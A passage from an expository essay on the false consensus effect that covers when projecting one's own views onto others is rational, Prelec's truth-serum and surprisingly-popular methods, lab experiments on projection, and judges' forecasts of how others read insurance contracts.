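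One person's answer can be evidence about another's without influencing it, because both answers can have a common cause. In *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, Vanberg (2019) imagines two tourists choosing between two foods that neither has seen before. The first thinks food A looks better. His preference doesn't affect the other tourist's, but they probably grew up with similar food, so whatever makes A look good to him may also make it look good to her. He should therefore expect her to choose A. Similarly, Nora's opinion of an application doesn't influence Tomas if he never hears it, but the application's quality influences them both.

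Researchers who run experiments on trust and cooperation often find that people expect others to behave as they do, and may conclude that the expectation caused the behavior. The economist Vanberg's model produces the same correlation even though expectations have no effect on behavior. Likewise, a student's decision to wear the sandwich board could have shaped her estimate of other students' decisions even if she had no wish to fit in.

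### How often two people agree

If 70% of reviewers would fund an application, two reviewers picked at random will both fund it 49% of the time and both reject it 9% of the time, so they will agree 58% of the time. If a share *p* would fund it, the chance of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

| Share holding the view | Chance that two random people agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
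| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |

The chance never falls below 50%, because the expression equals 1/2 + 2(*p* − 1/2)², and a square can't be negative. So a typical member of the group who always guesses that the next person will agree with her on yes-or-no questions can expect to be right at least half the time. When a question has more options, agreement can be much rarer. With four equally popular options it is 25%, the same as the chance of being right by picking an option at random.

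The 58% chance of agreement applies to a reviewer who doesn't know whether she is in the majority. A reviewer who knows that 70% would fund the application should expect a random colleague to agree with her 70% of the time if she would fund it and 30% of the time if she wouldn't. The average over all reviewers is 58%.

People confuse the share of all pairs that match with the chance that a particular person's partner matches. Dawes gives an example in which 80% of people dream in color and couples pair up without regard to their dreams. The partners then match in 68% of couples. When judges learned this and heard that one partner dreams in color, they put the chance that the other does too at 68%. The right answer is 80%, since partners' dreams are unrelated. Dawes suspects that people find it easy to imagine that similar dreamers seek each other out.

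In Vanberg's model, a person's own choice is stronger evidence of what others will choose than of what they expect him to choose. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and each person gets a private signal that points to the true state with probability *p*. Two people get the same signal with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.7, a tourist who chooses A should think there is a 58% chance that a second tourist will also choose A. Since she reasons in the same way from her own signal, he should expect her, on average, to give only a 51% chance to his choosing A.

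### Self-validity

The same logic applies to a person's answers across many questions. Krueger and Clement use "self-validity" to mean the correlation between a person's answers and how common those answers are. It is high for people with ordinary tastes and negative for people whose tastes are consistently unusual.

In one example, actors A and B each appeal to 70% of moviegoers, while C and D each appeal to 30%. Whether a moviegoer likes one actor has no bearing on whether she likes another. Her tastes are typical if she likes A and B and dislikes C and D. The table groups people by how many of their four tastes are in the minority.

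| Tastes in the minority | Share of moviegoers | Self-validity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1 |
| One | 41% | 0.58 |
| Two, liking some actors and not others | 18% | 0 |
| Two, liking all the actors or none | 9% | Undefined |
| Three or four | 8% | Negative |

Self-validity is positive for 65% of moviegoers and negative for only 8%, so most people are right to assume that the actors they like are more popular than the ones they don't. The correlation is undefined for people who like all the actors or none, because their answers don't vary.

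Suppose 70% of people like actors A and B, and 30% like C and D. A moviegoer who likes A, B and C but not D has one minority taste, her liking for C. If she doesn't know which of her tastes is the unusual one, her best strategy is to assume that she is in the majority on all four actors. But she still has to decide how large each majority is. If she estimates 80% for each actor she likes and 20% for D, she will be 10 points too high on A and B, 50 too high on C and 10 too low on D. If she estimates 60% and 40% instead, she will be 10 points too low on A and B, 30 too high on C and 10 too high on D. She ranks the actors in the same order both times but projects too much only the first time. Positive self-validity means she should lean toward her own tastes, but how far depends on how lopsided opinions usually are.

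Krueger and Clement also measured self-validity by asking 122 Brown University students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and what percentage of adults would agree with each. The students' average self-validity was 0.18, and it would probably have been higher if the researchers had not left out statements that more than 80% or fewer than 20% of people agree with. The students' estimates were poor, with an average correlation of only 0.07 with the true percentages. When Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, the correlation fell to about 0.01, so nearly all of the little accuracy the students had came from projection.

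### Whether more projection would have helped

Hoch's participants predicted the attitudes of one of three targets: the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. Hoch modeled how much weight each participant should have given their own position relative to what else they knew about the target. For example, suppose Nora would give an application 8, and her other knowledge suggests a typical reviewer would give it 6. Equal weights produce a forecast of 7, and a heavier weight on her own score moves the forecast toward 8.

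Participants expected others to agree with them a good deal, yet 65% would have predicted more accurately by giving their own position more weight. When predicting the average consumer, 63% projected too much, compared with only 24% for spouses and 16% for fellow students.

According to Dawes, the participants who predicted consumers badly were business students whose own answers were negatively related to those of consumers. Consumers who made the same kind of prediction gave their own answers too little weight. A person's own answer predicted the answers of similar people well but those of dissimilar people badly, and the business students didn't adjust enough for the difference.

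Some participants overestimated how much others agreed with them, yet would have predicted better by relying more on their own views. Hoch's explanation is that they had trouble finding other useful information about the target and using it consistently, so they often had a bad reason for departing from their own views. A 1996 study by Dawes and Matthew Mulford found this more directly. Students in Oregon guessed how most Berkeley students had answered yes-or-no items on a personality test. Their guesses were quite accurate when they expected the majority to share their own answer, but had no accuracy when they expected the majority to differ.

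Nisbett and Kunda found that students' estimates of the average student were closer to the truth than the students' own positions were. One's own position can still be useful evidence, because moving an estimate partway toward it can improve the estimate even if adopting that position outright would make it worse. The students were also estimating an average, which for many habits and attitudes is near the middle of the scale, so even a student with extreme habits could guess it.

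### What happens when everyone's estimates are pooled

If everyone projects, their average estimate is informative about the true share. Suppose everyone starts with the same Beta(*a*, *b*) prior and counts their own answer as one observation. If a share *p* of them hold the view, the average estimate will be (*a* + *p*)/(*a* + *b* + 1). With the urn prior (*a* = *b* = 1), a view that 20% hold gets an average estimate of 40%, and a view that 80% hold gets 60%. These averages are too close to the middle, but they rank the views correctly, even though each person observed only their own answer.

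Data Colada, a blog about behavioral research, describes a survey on grocery shopping that fits this pattern. For every product, people who bought it gave a higher estimate of its popularity than people who didn't. Yet across products, the average estimate had a 0.95 correlation with the actual percentage of buyers. Projection can't fully explain this accuracy, since shoppers also know that more people buy milk than most other things. But it didn't make the group inaccurate, because buyers' and non-buyers' errors largely offset each other.

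Comparing the true share *p* with the average estimate also shows whether a view is more common than people expected. The true share is larger than the average estimate exactly when *p* is larger than *a*/(*a* + *b*), the estimate people would have made before considering their own answers. Drazen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, developed two methods that use this comparison.

### Rewarding honest answers

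Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) is a way of paying people for honest answers to questions that no one can check. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Respondents earn points for accurate predictions, and more points if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the points for an answer as the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share.

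Suppose a funder asks its reviewers, who share the urn prior, whether they have ever scored an application without reading all of it. A reviewer who has done this should estimate that 67% of reviewers have. She should expect the average prediction to be lower, at about 56%, because reviewers who read everything will give low estimates. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than predicted and "no" to be less common, at 33% against a prediction of 44%, so she will expect to earn more by admitting it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who has always read everything should expect to earn more by answering "no".

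Bayesian truth serum gives an answer a higher score when it is more common than respondents predicted. This rewards honesty because people project their own answers onto others. If everyone predicted the same share whatever they had done themselves, no one would have reason to expect their true answer to be more common than predicted. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec used the method in a survey of questionable research practices, which people have an obvious motive to lie about.

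### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues use the same pair of questions to find the right answer when most people are wrong. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who said no probably knew that.

The remedy is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which respondents know how people would vote if Philadelphia were the capital and if it weren't, but don't know which is the case. If it were the capital, 20 in 21 people would say yes. If it weren't, 2 in 3 still would, because the city is so well known. Before considering their own information, respondents put the chance that it is the capital at 7 in 12.

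By Bayes's rule, someone who leans toward yes should be 67% confident in that answer. She weights the two possible yes shares by their probabilities (2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3) and predicts that 86% will say yes. Someone who leans toward no is 83% confident in that answer and predicts that 71% will say yes. Since 67% of respondents say yes, the average prediction is 81%. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, 33% instead of 19%.

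A similar model for another question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, produces the same votes and confidence levels, but this time the correct answer is yes.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence | 83% | 83% |
| Yes voters' prediction of the yes vote | 86% | 50% |
| No voters' prediction of the yes vote | 71% | 25% |
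| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Votes and confidence alone cannot distinguish the two questions, but people's predictions of the vote can, because they reflect what people know about how others tend to vote. In both questions, yes voters predict more yes votes than no voters do, so a false consensus effect appears even though everyone reasons perfectly.

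Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so provided little information.

The art results are the closest to a grant panel. Gallery professionals judged whether each of 90 modern works was worth more than $30,000. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognizing a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the panel had only a 10% chance. Every professional knew that expensive works are rare, so a majority vote counted this shared belief once for each voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

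Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for panel decisions about scientific merit. If Nora's panel expects 10% of reviewers to call an application outstanding and 30% do, the enthusiasts may have noticed something that the others missed. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that respondents reason ideally, and it covers only questions that have a best answer given the available evidence. If reviewers differ only in taste, a surprisingly popular opinion only shows that a taste is more common than they expected.

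### Where the argument stops

The people who knew about Harrisburg did not expect most others to agree with them, because they knew that many people lacked the relevant fact. In the model from McCoy and Prelec's *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), a person's answer and her prediction both follow from her private information, and her answer does not itself determine her prediction. Nora should therefore consider where her opinion came from. If she likes an application because its argument is clear, Tomas can probably see that too, but if she likes it because she once worked with the rare instrument it relies on, her opinion is much weaker evidence of his.

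Her own opinion also counts for less as she learns what others think. If she starts with the urn prior and learns how 20 other reviewers decided, switching her own vote should change her estimate by about 4 points, compared with 33 points when she knew no one else's decision. Her vote should count no more than anyone else's. If one randomly chosen reviewer disagrees with her and she had no reason to expect either view to be more common, the two opinions cancel out and her estimate should return to 50%. If she had expected 70% of reviewers to support the application, and that expectation was worth ten observations, one vote on each side would lower her estimate to 67%, because the rejection was more surprising than the vote of support.

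Counting oneself as one observation also requires belonging to the group being predicted. Hoch's business students belonged to the group when they predicted other business students, but not when they predicted the average consumer.

The argument shows that a gap of a certain size is correct, but people could produce that gap without reasoning correctly. Krueger and Clement doubt that the average person can do the calculation, and suggest that people project automatically because their own view comes to mind and seems normal. Such people would look like good statisticians when their own answer was their only evidence. But they would project just as much after learning what 20 other people had decided, when their own answer should hardly matter.

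## Tests of whether people project too much

People who hold a view and people who reject it can differ by 20 points in their estimates of its support without either group reasoning badly, because the right gap depends on what else they know. A gap alone therefore doesn't show that people project too much. Researchers can test for that by comparing people's estimates with the truth across many questions, or by giving everyone the same information and checking whether their estimates still differ.

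### Measuring the excess

Krueger and Clement compared estimates with the truth. Suppose Nora estimates, for each of 40 applications, what share of reviewers would fund it, and the funder later counts the votes. Her error on each application is her estimate minus the true share. If she projects by the right amount, her errors will be roughly uncorrelated with her own votes. If she projects too much, she will tend to overestimate support for the applications she would fund and underestimate it for the others. The correlation between her errors and her votes measures the excess. For the moviegoer who liked three of the four actors, it is 0.66 if she puts every majority at 80% and −0.17 if she puts every majority at 60%.

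The economists Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel used a test that doesn't require knowing the true shares. Suppose Nora votes to fund an application, Tomas and two other reviewers vote against it, and all four then see the votes, so they have the same evidence. If Nora predicts that half of all other reviewers would fund the application and Tomas predicts 30%, at least one of them is giving too much weight to their own vote, unless they started with different beliefs. Those initial differences should matter less over many groups if they aren't correlated with people's votes.

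### Warnings and feedback

Krueger and Clement's first experiment was the survey of 122 students that they used to measure self-validity. Before estimating what percentage of adults would agree with each of the 40 statements, some students read a warning that people usually overestimate support for statements they agree with and underestimate it for statements they disagree with. Others saw the true percentage after each estimate, and the rest got both kinds of help or neither.

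Students who agreed with a statement gave higher estimates of the percentage of adults who agree than students who disagreed, for all 40 statements. For example, 52% of adults agree with "I have no fear of spiders". Students who agreed estimated 51%, and students who disagreed estimated 37%.

| Help given | Gap between those who agreed and disagreed | Correlation between errors and own answers | Average error |
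|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 points | 0.12 | 22.4 points |
| Warning | 12.0 points | 0.15 | 22.5 points |
| True percentages | 10.9 points | 0.16 | 18.3 points |
| Both | 9.1 points | 0.22 | 19.3 points |

Neither kind of help reliably changed the gap or the correlation. Seeing the true percentages reduced the average error by about 4 points because students learned to guess less extremely, but they still erred toward their own answers.

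Projection still helped the students, since it accounted for nearly all of what little accuracy they had. But students with unusual opinions projected as much as those with typical ones, so the unusual students over-projected the most.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the excess. The true shares for the 40 statements averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. By the formula for the warranted gap, a randomly chosen adult who knew this but knew nothing about the individual statements should show a gap of about 10 points. The students' average gap was 11 points. However, a randomly chosen adult's self-validity would average about 0.32, while the students' was 0.18, which warrants a gap of only about 6 points. So nearly half of the students' gap was excess, and most of that excess came from treating themselves as typical adults.

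The choice of statements may also have contributed, since Krueger and Clement left out those with the most lopsided majorities. People should project more on questions that produce such majorities, so a student who expected the usual mixture of questions would have projected too much on the statements that remained.

### One stranger's answer

The second experiment used a single statement, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Each of 97 students answered it and estimated how many people would agree. They then saw the answer of another participant, supposedly picked at random from a database, and guessed what that person would have estimated. Finally, they gave their own estimate again.

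| Average final estimate | Other person agreed | Other person disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Student agreed | 71% | 59% |
| Student disagreed | 47% | 40% |

A student's own answer changed the final estimate by 21 points on average, while the other person's answer changed it by less than 10. When the two answers differed, every student had seen one person agree and one disagree, counting themselves, so their estimates should have been about the same. But students who had agreed estimated 59%, while those who had disagreed estimated 47%.

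The students knew that other people project. They expected someone who agreed with the statement to estimate 66% and someone who disagreed to estimate 48%, an 18-point gap nearly as wide as the one between their own first estimates. But they didn't treat their own estimates as needing the same correction.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much weight the students gave to their own answers. The computer assigned the other person's answer at random, so it carried no further information. But a student who is easily hurt by criticism may also have sensitive friends, or may notice more often when criticism upsets someone. The 21 points therefore include the effect of everything else that the two groups knew or remembered.

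### Twenty people who all agreed

In the third experiment, Krueger and Clement asked 222 students to imagine the sandwich-board request and estimate how many Stanford students had agreed to it. The students gave a new estimate after imagining that they had met one participant who had agreed, then after learning of three, and finally of 20, who had all agreed. Another 97 students did the same with blue chips drawn from an urn in which every mixture of red and blue was equally likely.

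At the start, students who would have worn the board gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. After hearing about 20 people who all agreed, the first group estimated 67% and the second 52%, so the gap was still 15 points. A student's own choice is only one more observation on top of those 20, so it should make a difference of less than 5 points. The new information raised both groups' estimates but did not reliably shrink the gap.

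The estimates were also far too low. If 52% of students would really agree, the chance that 20 randomly chosen students would all agree is about two in a million. Students who drew chips from an urn came closer but still guessed too low. After 20 blue chips, they estimated that 84% of the urn was blue, when the best estimate was 95%. After one blue chip, three-quarters of them said 50%, when the best estimate was 67%.

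The students underused every kind of evidence except their own reaction. Learning that one other person had agreed did not significantly change their estimates, but the estimates of students who imagined agreeing differed by 20 points from those of students who did not. Krueger and Clement conclude that people do not treat themselves as one member of a sample, and speculate that automatic projection is a remnant of an infant's belief that everyone is alike.

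The students may instead have doubted the evidence. They had to imagine meeting 20 participants by chance, and someone who finds the request embarrassing might suspect that only those who agreed to it would talk about it. Participants who can see real people's choices have less reason to doubt them.

### Real choices and payment for accuracy

In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2001) had 16 people in each session make a series of choices, such as whether to receive their payment immediately or a month later with 10% interest. Participants also predicted how others in the session had chosen, and could earn money for accurate predictions. In half of the rounds, they first learned what four randomly chosen people had decided, then predicted the choices of the other eleven.

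Participants used their own choices as evidence, but in all five sessions they gave their own choice less weight than the choices they were shown from other people. This is the opposite of a truly false consensus effect. Engelmann and Strobel could not detect such an effect in the rounds where participants weren't shown other people's choices either.

Engelmann and Strobel then tested whether people would use the information if they had to work it out. *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (2012) reports the experiment, which they first described in a 2004 working paper. At the University of Bonn, 128 participants, mostly economics students, each started with €10 and belonged to an anonymous group of four. Any member could choose a lottery that took €2 from everyone in the group and gave €10 to one of the four at random. Participants then estimated how many of the 12 people in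 the other groups had chosen a lottery, and an exactly correct answer earned €15.

Some participants learned how many people in their group had chosen a lottery. Others saw only their own earnings, from which they could work out the same number. For example, someone who ended with €16 must have paid for two lotteries and won one of them (10 − 4 + 10). If she had chosen a lottery herself, exactly one other member of her group had too.

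The table covers the groups in which some people chose a lottery and others did not. The gap is the average estimate of those who chose a lottery minus the average estimate of those who didn't, so a positive gap means that people leaned toward their own choice. Everyone in a group had the same evidence, so the gap should have been zero.

| What participants learned | Mixed groups | Groups with a positive gap | Average gap, out of 12 people |
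|---|---|---|---|
| The number of lotteries | 9 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Only their own earnings | 10 | 10 | +3.7 |
| The number of lotteries, after guessing it first | 6 | 1 | −1.2 |

Participants who saw only their earnings showed a strong truly false consensus effect, equivalent to about 31 percentage points. Most of them seem not to have noticed that their earnings contained useful information. They took an average of 59 seconds to make their estimates, compared with 77 seconds for those who saw the number of lotteries. Eleven of the 48 said they had used the number of lotteries in their group, and ten of those had worked it out correctly. Engelmann and Strobel therefore attribute the effect to a failure to notice information rather than a special attachment to one's own view.

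The people who guessed first also showed that people can readily revise an opinion after stating it. Before they learned what their group had done, 21 of the 23 who chose a lottery expected at least two of the other three members to do the same. Six of the nine who did not choose one expected at most one of the other three to do so. After seeing the real number, everyone who had guessed wrong revised their guess in the right direction.

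Yet removing the excess did not improve the forecasts. Of the 48 people who saw the number of lotteries, 6 estimated exactly right, compared with 10 of the 48 who saw only their earnings. Those who saw the number of lotteries also had a slightly larger average error, 3.1 people against 2.7, and relied too heavily on their own group of four. In the three groups where everyone chose a lottery, members estimated on average that more than 10 of the other 12 people had done so, although only 61% of all participants chose one.

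### Judging one's own place in a group

In *False Consensus in Economic Agents* (2011), the economists Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi studied facts that people learn in everyday life instead of choices made in a laboratory. They asked 154 students at the University of Warwick for their height, weight, happiness, political position and brand of phone. The students then estimated, for example, what percentage of fellow students were less happy than they were. Each could earn £5 if one of their answers, picked at random, was within 10% of the truth.

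Students near the extremes thought they were closer to the middle than they were. Two students 40 places apart in a ranking of 100 students by happiness placed themselves only about 15 places apart. For the same 40-place difference, the gap was about 19 places for politics, 22 for weight and 30 for height. Owners of unusual phones overestimated how many people had the same brand, while owners of the most popular brand were about right.

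Proto and Sgroi argue that a lack of information cannot explain the bias, because students see each other's height and weight every day. In a later version, *Biased Beliefs and Imperfect Information* (2017), they describe the bias as smaller for these traits but still present. They suggest that people have limited attention and may also prefer not to think of themselves as unusual.

But the rankings don't show that students relied too much on themselves. Suppose every student guessed her own rank honestly but with some uncertainty. Very happy students are already near the top, so they can't overestimate their rank by much but can easily underestimate it. Their guesses will therefore average below their true rank, and for the same reason very unhappy students' guesses will average above theirs. This would happen even if nobody imagined that other people were like them.

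Students' estimates of averages are more useful evidence. Happier students thought the average student was happier, which is reasonable if they know little about other people's happiness. Height and weight are better tests, because students who have seen hundreds of others should learn almost nothing about the average from their own bodies. Heavier students of both sexes still gave higher estimates of average weight for their own sex. Height is the most visible of the traits, and students' own height did not significantly affect their estimates of the average, though taller men did give higher estimates for the tallest tenth.

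### Dawes and Mulford's objection

The problem with the rankings resembles one that Dawes and Mulford (1996) raised about overconfidence in *The False Consensus Effect and Overconfidence*. Psychologists often find that people who are very confident in their answers are right less often than their confidence implies. Dawes and Mulford argue that such results follow from the way researchers group the data. Suppose people who are 90% sure of their answers are right 75% of the time, which looks like overconfidence. Because confidence and accuracy are only loosely related, researchers who group the same data by accuracy instead may find that people are only 75% sure of their answers to the questions they get right 90% of the time, which looks like underconfidence.

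They also call the evidence for the false consensus effect "inadequate and logically flawed". In their study of students in Oregon, those who more often expected the majority to be like them made more accurate predictions. This held when they compared different people on the same question and different questions answered by the same person.

That finding is strong evidence against telling people to ignore their own opinions, but it doesn't show that people project by the right amount. Krueger and Clement also found that projection was the source of nearly all their students' accuracy, yet the students' errors leaned toward their own answers. If a forecast should move 5 points toward the forecaster's own opinion, someone who moves it 10 points will be just as accurate as someone who doesn't move it. Someone who moves it 7 points will be more accurate than both, although she still projects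 too much.

### Ignoring other people or failing to look

Engelmann and Strobel's explanation fits their own results but not all of Krueger and Clement's. The students who heard about 20 people still leaned toward their own answer, even though they did not have to work anything out. The two sets of experiments differ in at least three other ways.

Payment is the first possible explanation, but it can't be the only one, because participants who saw only their earnings could win €15 and still leaned heavily toward their own choices. Engelmann and Strobel also describe a survey experiment by Heijden, Nelissen and Potters (2003) on opinions about tax deductions. The gap between the two camps narrowed when participants received arguments about the issue and payment for accuracy, but payment made the estimates less accurate.

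The studies also differ in whether the information was believable. The Bonn participants learned what people in the same room had just done with real money, while Krueger and Clement's students imagined people they had met or saw an answer from a database.

The questions also differed in how personal they were. Few people have firm feelings about a lottery they learned of ten minutes ago, but most know whether criticism hurts them and can easily imagine wearing a sandwich board. People have reasons and memories that make a personal reaction seem natural, and these may be hard to set aside even when they know how 20 other people reacted.

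An experiment by Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020) fits this last explanation. They used two urns, one with two dark balls and one light ball, the other with two light balls and one dark. They picked an urn at random, drew a ball for player A, put it back, and drew another for player B. Player A saw only her own ball and had to guess the color of B's. If both urns were equally likely and she drew a dark ball, the chance that B's was also dark was 5/9. Many participants responded when the researchers changed how likely each urn was, but not to the color of their own ball, which chance had assigned to them. Krueger and Clement's students, by contrast, relied heavily on their own reactions, so people do not seem to give extra weight to just any fact about themselves.

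Research on learning from others also suggests that people underuse other people's views. According to *Majority rules*, a review of how people combine opinions, people's main bias is giving too much weight to their own earlier beliefs when a few others agree on something different. In some of these experiments, participants choose in turn, each with private evidence and knowledge of the earlier choices. They often follow their own evidence when it conflicts with those choices. As in Bonn, they have to infer what the others knew, and many may not try.

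People don't always project noticeably, even when nobody has told them outright what others prefer. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 participants alternated between making their own choices and predicting someone else's. The researchers estimated each participant's preferences from their choices, and the preferences they attributed to the other person from their predictions. The correlations between the two ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none was significant. With 73 participants, the study could easily have missed a weak tendency to project, but probably not a strong one.

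On this evidence, people both fail to look for information about others and underuse some of what they receive. The evidence for the failure to look is stronger, because Engelmann and Strobel varied only how participants got the information and the effect reversed. The underuse is less certain, since the evidence comes mainly from students who were imagining a situation or answering an unpaid question. Underuse may still be common in grant panels, where reviewers usually care about their opinions and few check the scores from earlier rounds before predicting a colleague's.

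### What reduces the excess

Trying to ignore one's own view can increase false consensus. Herzog, Hattula and Dahl (2021) studied marketing managers who had to predict what consumers would like. The managers most often tried to avoid false consensus by setting their own preferences aside. This reduced the effect among managers who were sure of their preferences, but could increase it among those who were unsure. Nora is therefore more likely to benefit from trying to ignore her 8 if she is confident in it. If she is wavering between a 6 and an 8, trying to ignore her opinion may make her rely on it more.

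Showing reviewers what other people decided has worked better. A funder could print the distribution of last year's scores next to the box where Nora enters her forecast, so she doesn't have to look for it. The figures should come from real reviewers of similar applications, and she should know how the funder chose them.

Nora should also avoid the opposite mistake of trusting a few votes too much, as the Bonn participants did. Suppose she and three colleagues all vote to fund an application. If she knew nothing else about how reviewers vote, she should estimate that 83% of other reviewers would fund it. If her earlier experience suggested an even split and carried as much weight as ten observations, she should estimate 64%.

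## How well evaluators predict other evaluators

Most participants in these tests were students guessing about lotteries, sandwich boards or one another's habits. Judges, underwriters and scholars, by contrast, have spent years among colleagues who handle the same kinds of case, and a wrong guess about a colleague can lead to a ruling reversed on appeal, a lost customer or a rejected paper. One might therefore expect them to know when their own view is unusual.

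### Judges reading insurance contracts

Solan and colleagues tested this with two stories built around words that courts have interpreted in different ways. In one, workers at a company that sells sand for blasting equipment breathe in contaminated sand and develop silicosis, a lung disease. In the other, a ski lodge uses dynamite to level a building site, and the shock damages a house a quarter of a mile away. Readers said whether "pollution" caused the disease, or whether "earth movement" caused the damage, by answering yes, no or "can't decide". They then estimated how many of 100 volunteers would give the same answer.

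The researchers recruited 120 laypeople from the line at a concession stand in a park, and each read one story. For half, a "yes" meant the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant the insurer did not have to. This made almost no difference. In the pollution story, 14 of 30 people said yes in one version and 13 of 30 in the other, so readers weren't simply siding with the policyholder. The researchers also gave the stories to 64 state and federal judges at a conference, using only the version in which a "yes" released the insurer. The judges estimated agreement among 100 judges and, separately, among 100 laypeople.

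| Answer | Laypeople who gave it | Agreement they expected from laypeople | Judges who gave it | Agreement they expected from judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 45% | 61% | 12% | 70% |
| Pollution: no | 42% | 63% | 61% | 69% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 13% | 38% | 27% | 77% |
| Earth movement: yes | 40% | 67% | 23% | 71% |
| Earth movement: no | 40% | 63% | 71% | 73% |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 20% | 37% | 6% | 79% |

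On average, laypeople overestimated agreement with their own answer by 19 points for pollution and 24 points for earth movement. Judges overestimated agreement among judges by 26 points for pollution and 15 points for earth movement.

The judges agreed with one another more than the laypeople did, but their forecasts hardly depended on their own answers. In every row, judges expected 69% to 79% of their colleagues to agree with them. The judges who said no were about right. The four judges who thought pollution had caused the disease also expected about 70% agreement, but only 12% of the judges agreed with them. Some rows contain very few people, so the individual percentages are unreliable, but the general pattern is clearer because it appears in both stories.

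Judges who gave different answers also differed widely in their predictions about other judges. On pollution, those who said yes thought about 70% of judges would say yes, while the estimates of those who said no implied at most 31%. The gap was at least 38 points for pollution and at least 43 for earth movement. Among laypeople, the gaps were at least 23 and 30 points, respectively.

In the urn example, where a person's own answer is her only evidence, the gap should be only 33 points. The judges' wider gap would make sense if they assumed that nearly everyone reads most clauses the same way. Suppose a judge believes that 82% of judges usually agree on what a clause means, and that she is as likely as any other judge to be among them. She should then expect a randomly chosen colleague to agree with her about 70% of the time, which is close to what the judges said.

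For most contract language, that assumption is probably sound. Few people would dispute, for example, that a mudslide is earth movement. The assumption failed here because Solan and colleagues chose words that had already divided the courts, so part of the judges' overestimate comes from the choice of cases. The judges' mistake was to treat a hard case as an ordinary one, and they made it without much doubt. Of the 32 who reported how sure they were about the pollution story, 28 were at least moderately confident.

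The judges allowed for the difference between themselves and the public, but not enough. Those who said no about pollution expected 69% of judges and 50% of laypeople to agree with them. In fact, 42% of laypeople had said no. Overall, the judges overestimated agreement among laypeople by 17 points for pollution and 22 for earth movement. Laypeople's errors about one another were only about 2 points larger, so legal experience helped little in predicting how ordinary people read a contract.

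Predictions of how other people would interpret a text can affect the outcome of a lawsuit. Courts generally interpret an ambiguous insurance clause against the insurer that wrote it. A clause is ambiguous if reasonable people could read it in more than one way, so a judge deciding whether it is ambiguous is partly predicting how others would read it. If she overestimates how many would share her reading, she may rule that the clause is unambiguous and deny the policyholder that advantage.

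Judges often have better evidence than their own reading, because other courts have ruled on the same words, but they disagree about whether to use it. An Ohio appeals court held in 1934 that when courts in many places have reached conflicting conclusions about a clause, its ambiguity is settled. In *Park-Ohio v. Home Indemnity* (1992), a case about fumes from a leaking furnace, the federal Sixth Circuit rejected this reasoning and relied on its own reading. A court can defend that choice, since its job is to decide what the clause means and other courts may have got it wrong. But a record of other judges' decisions is a much better guide to how judges would read the clause than one court's impression. Solan and colleagues urge judges to take disagreement among courts seriously.

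### A larger test of contract reading

Results for two words give only limited support for a general claim. *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 1,380 online participants and 25 terms from home and vehicle insurance. The researchers wrote 46 sets of stories, each with three versions: one where they thought the policy clearly covered the claim, one where they thought it clearly did not, and one they expected to divide people.

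In one set, Tom's policy covers "wind damage", defined as damage from winds of at least 55 miles an hour. In the clearly covered version, such winds damage his roof. In the version clearly not covered, Tom is working on the roof in high winds when his phone rings, and he drops a heavy toolbox. In the controversial version, the wind drives waves from a nearby lake into the house. Each participant read one story of each kind, each about a different term.

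On the controversial stories, participants overestimated agreement with their own answer by 15 points on average, somewhat less than the laypeople in 2008. Their estimates also barely followed the real level of agreement, rising only about 2 points for every 10-point rise in the share of people who gave the same answer (a slope of 0.19). Answering yes instead of no raised the estimate by another 10 points, about as much as a 50-point difference in real agreement.

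A slope this flat mostly shows that people don't know which clauses are contested. Readers who had only their own answer to go on would give the same estimate every time, so the slope would be zero even if they reasoned perfectly. Because they couldn't tell controversial stories from clear ones, they would overestimate agreement on the former and underestimate it on the latter. Waldon and colleagues did find slight underestimates in some cases where participants largely agreed. Much of the 15 points could therefore come from people not knowing which cases are difficult, combined with the deliberate selection of difficult cases, rather than from excessive trust in their own reading.

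Waldon and colleagues also misjudged how people would read some of the words, even though they had good reason to think carefully about it. They expected nearly everyone to say no to the claims that were clearly not covered, but only 72% did. For some terms, including those in two stories about identity theft, people gave much the same answers in all three versions. Participants may have sympathized with the policyholder, but the researchers suspect that they showed some false consensus themselves when they designed the stories.

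### Law students forecasting a court

Lawyers have to forecast rulings because a client deciding whether to settle needs to know how a judge is likely to rule. Belitz, Engert and Michl (2016), in *Do lawyers know uncertainty when they see it?*, argue that a lawyer's forecast should depend strongly on her own view of the case, even if she is unbiased. In their model, judges and lawyers both try to work out what the law requires and make random errors.

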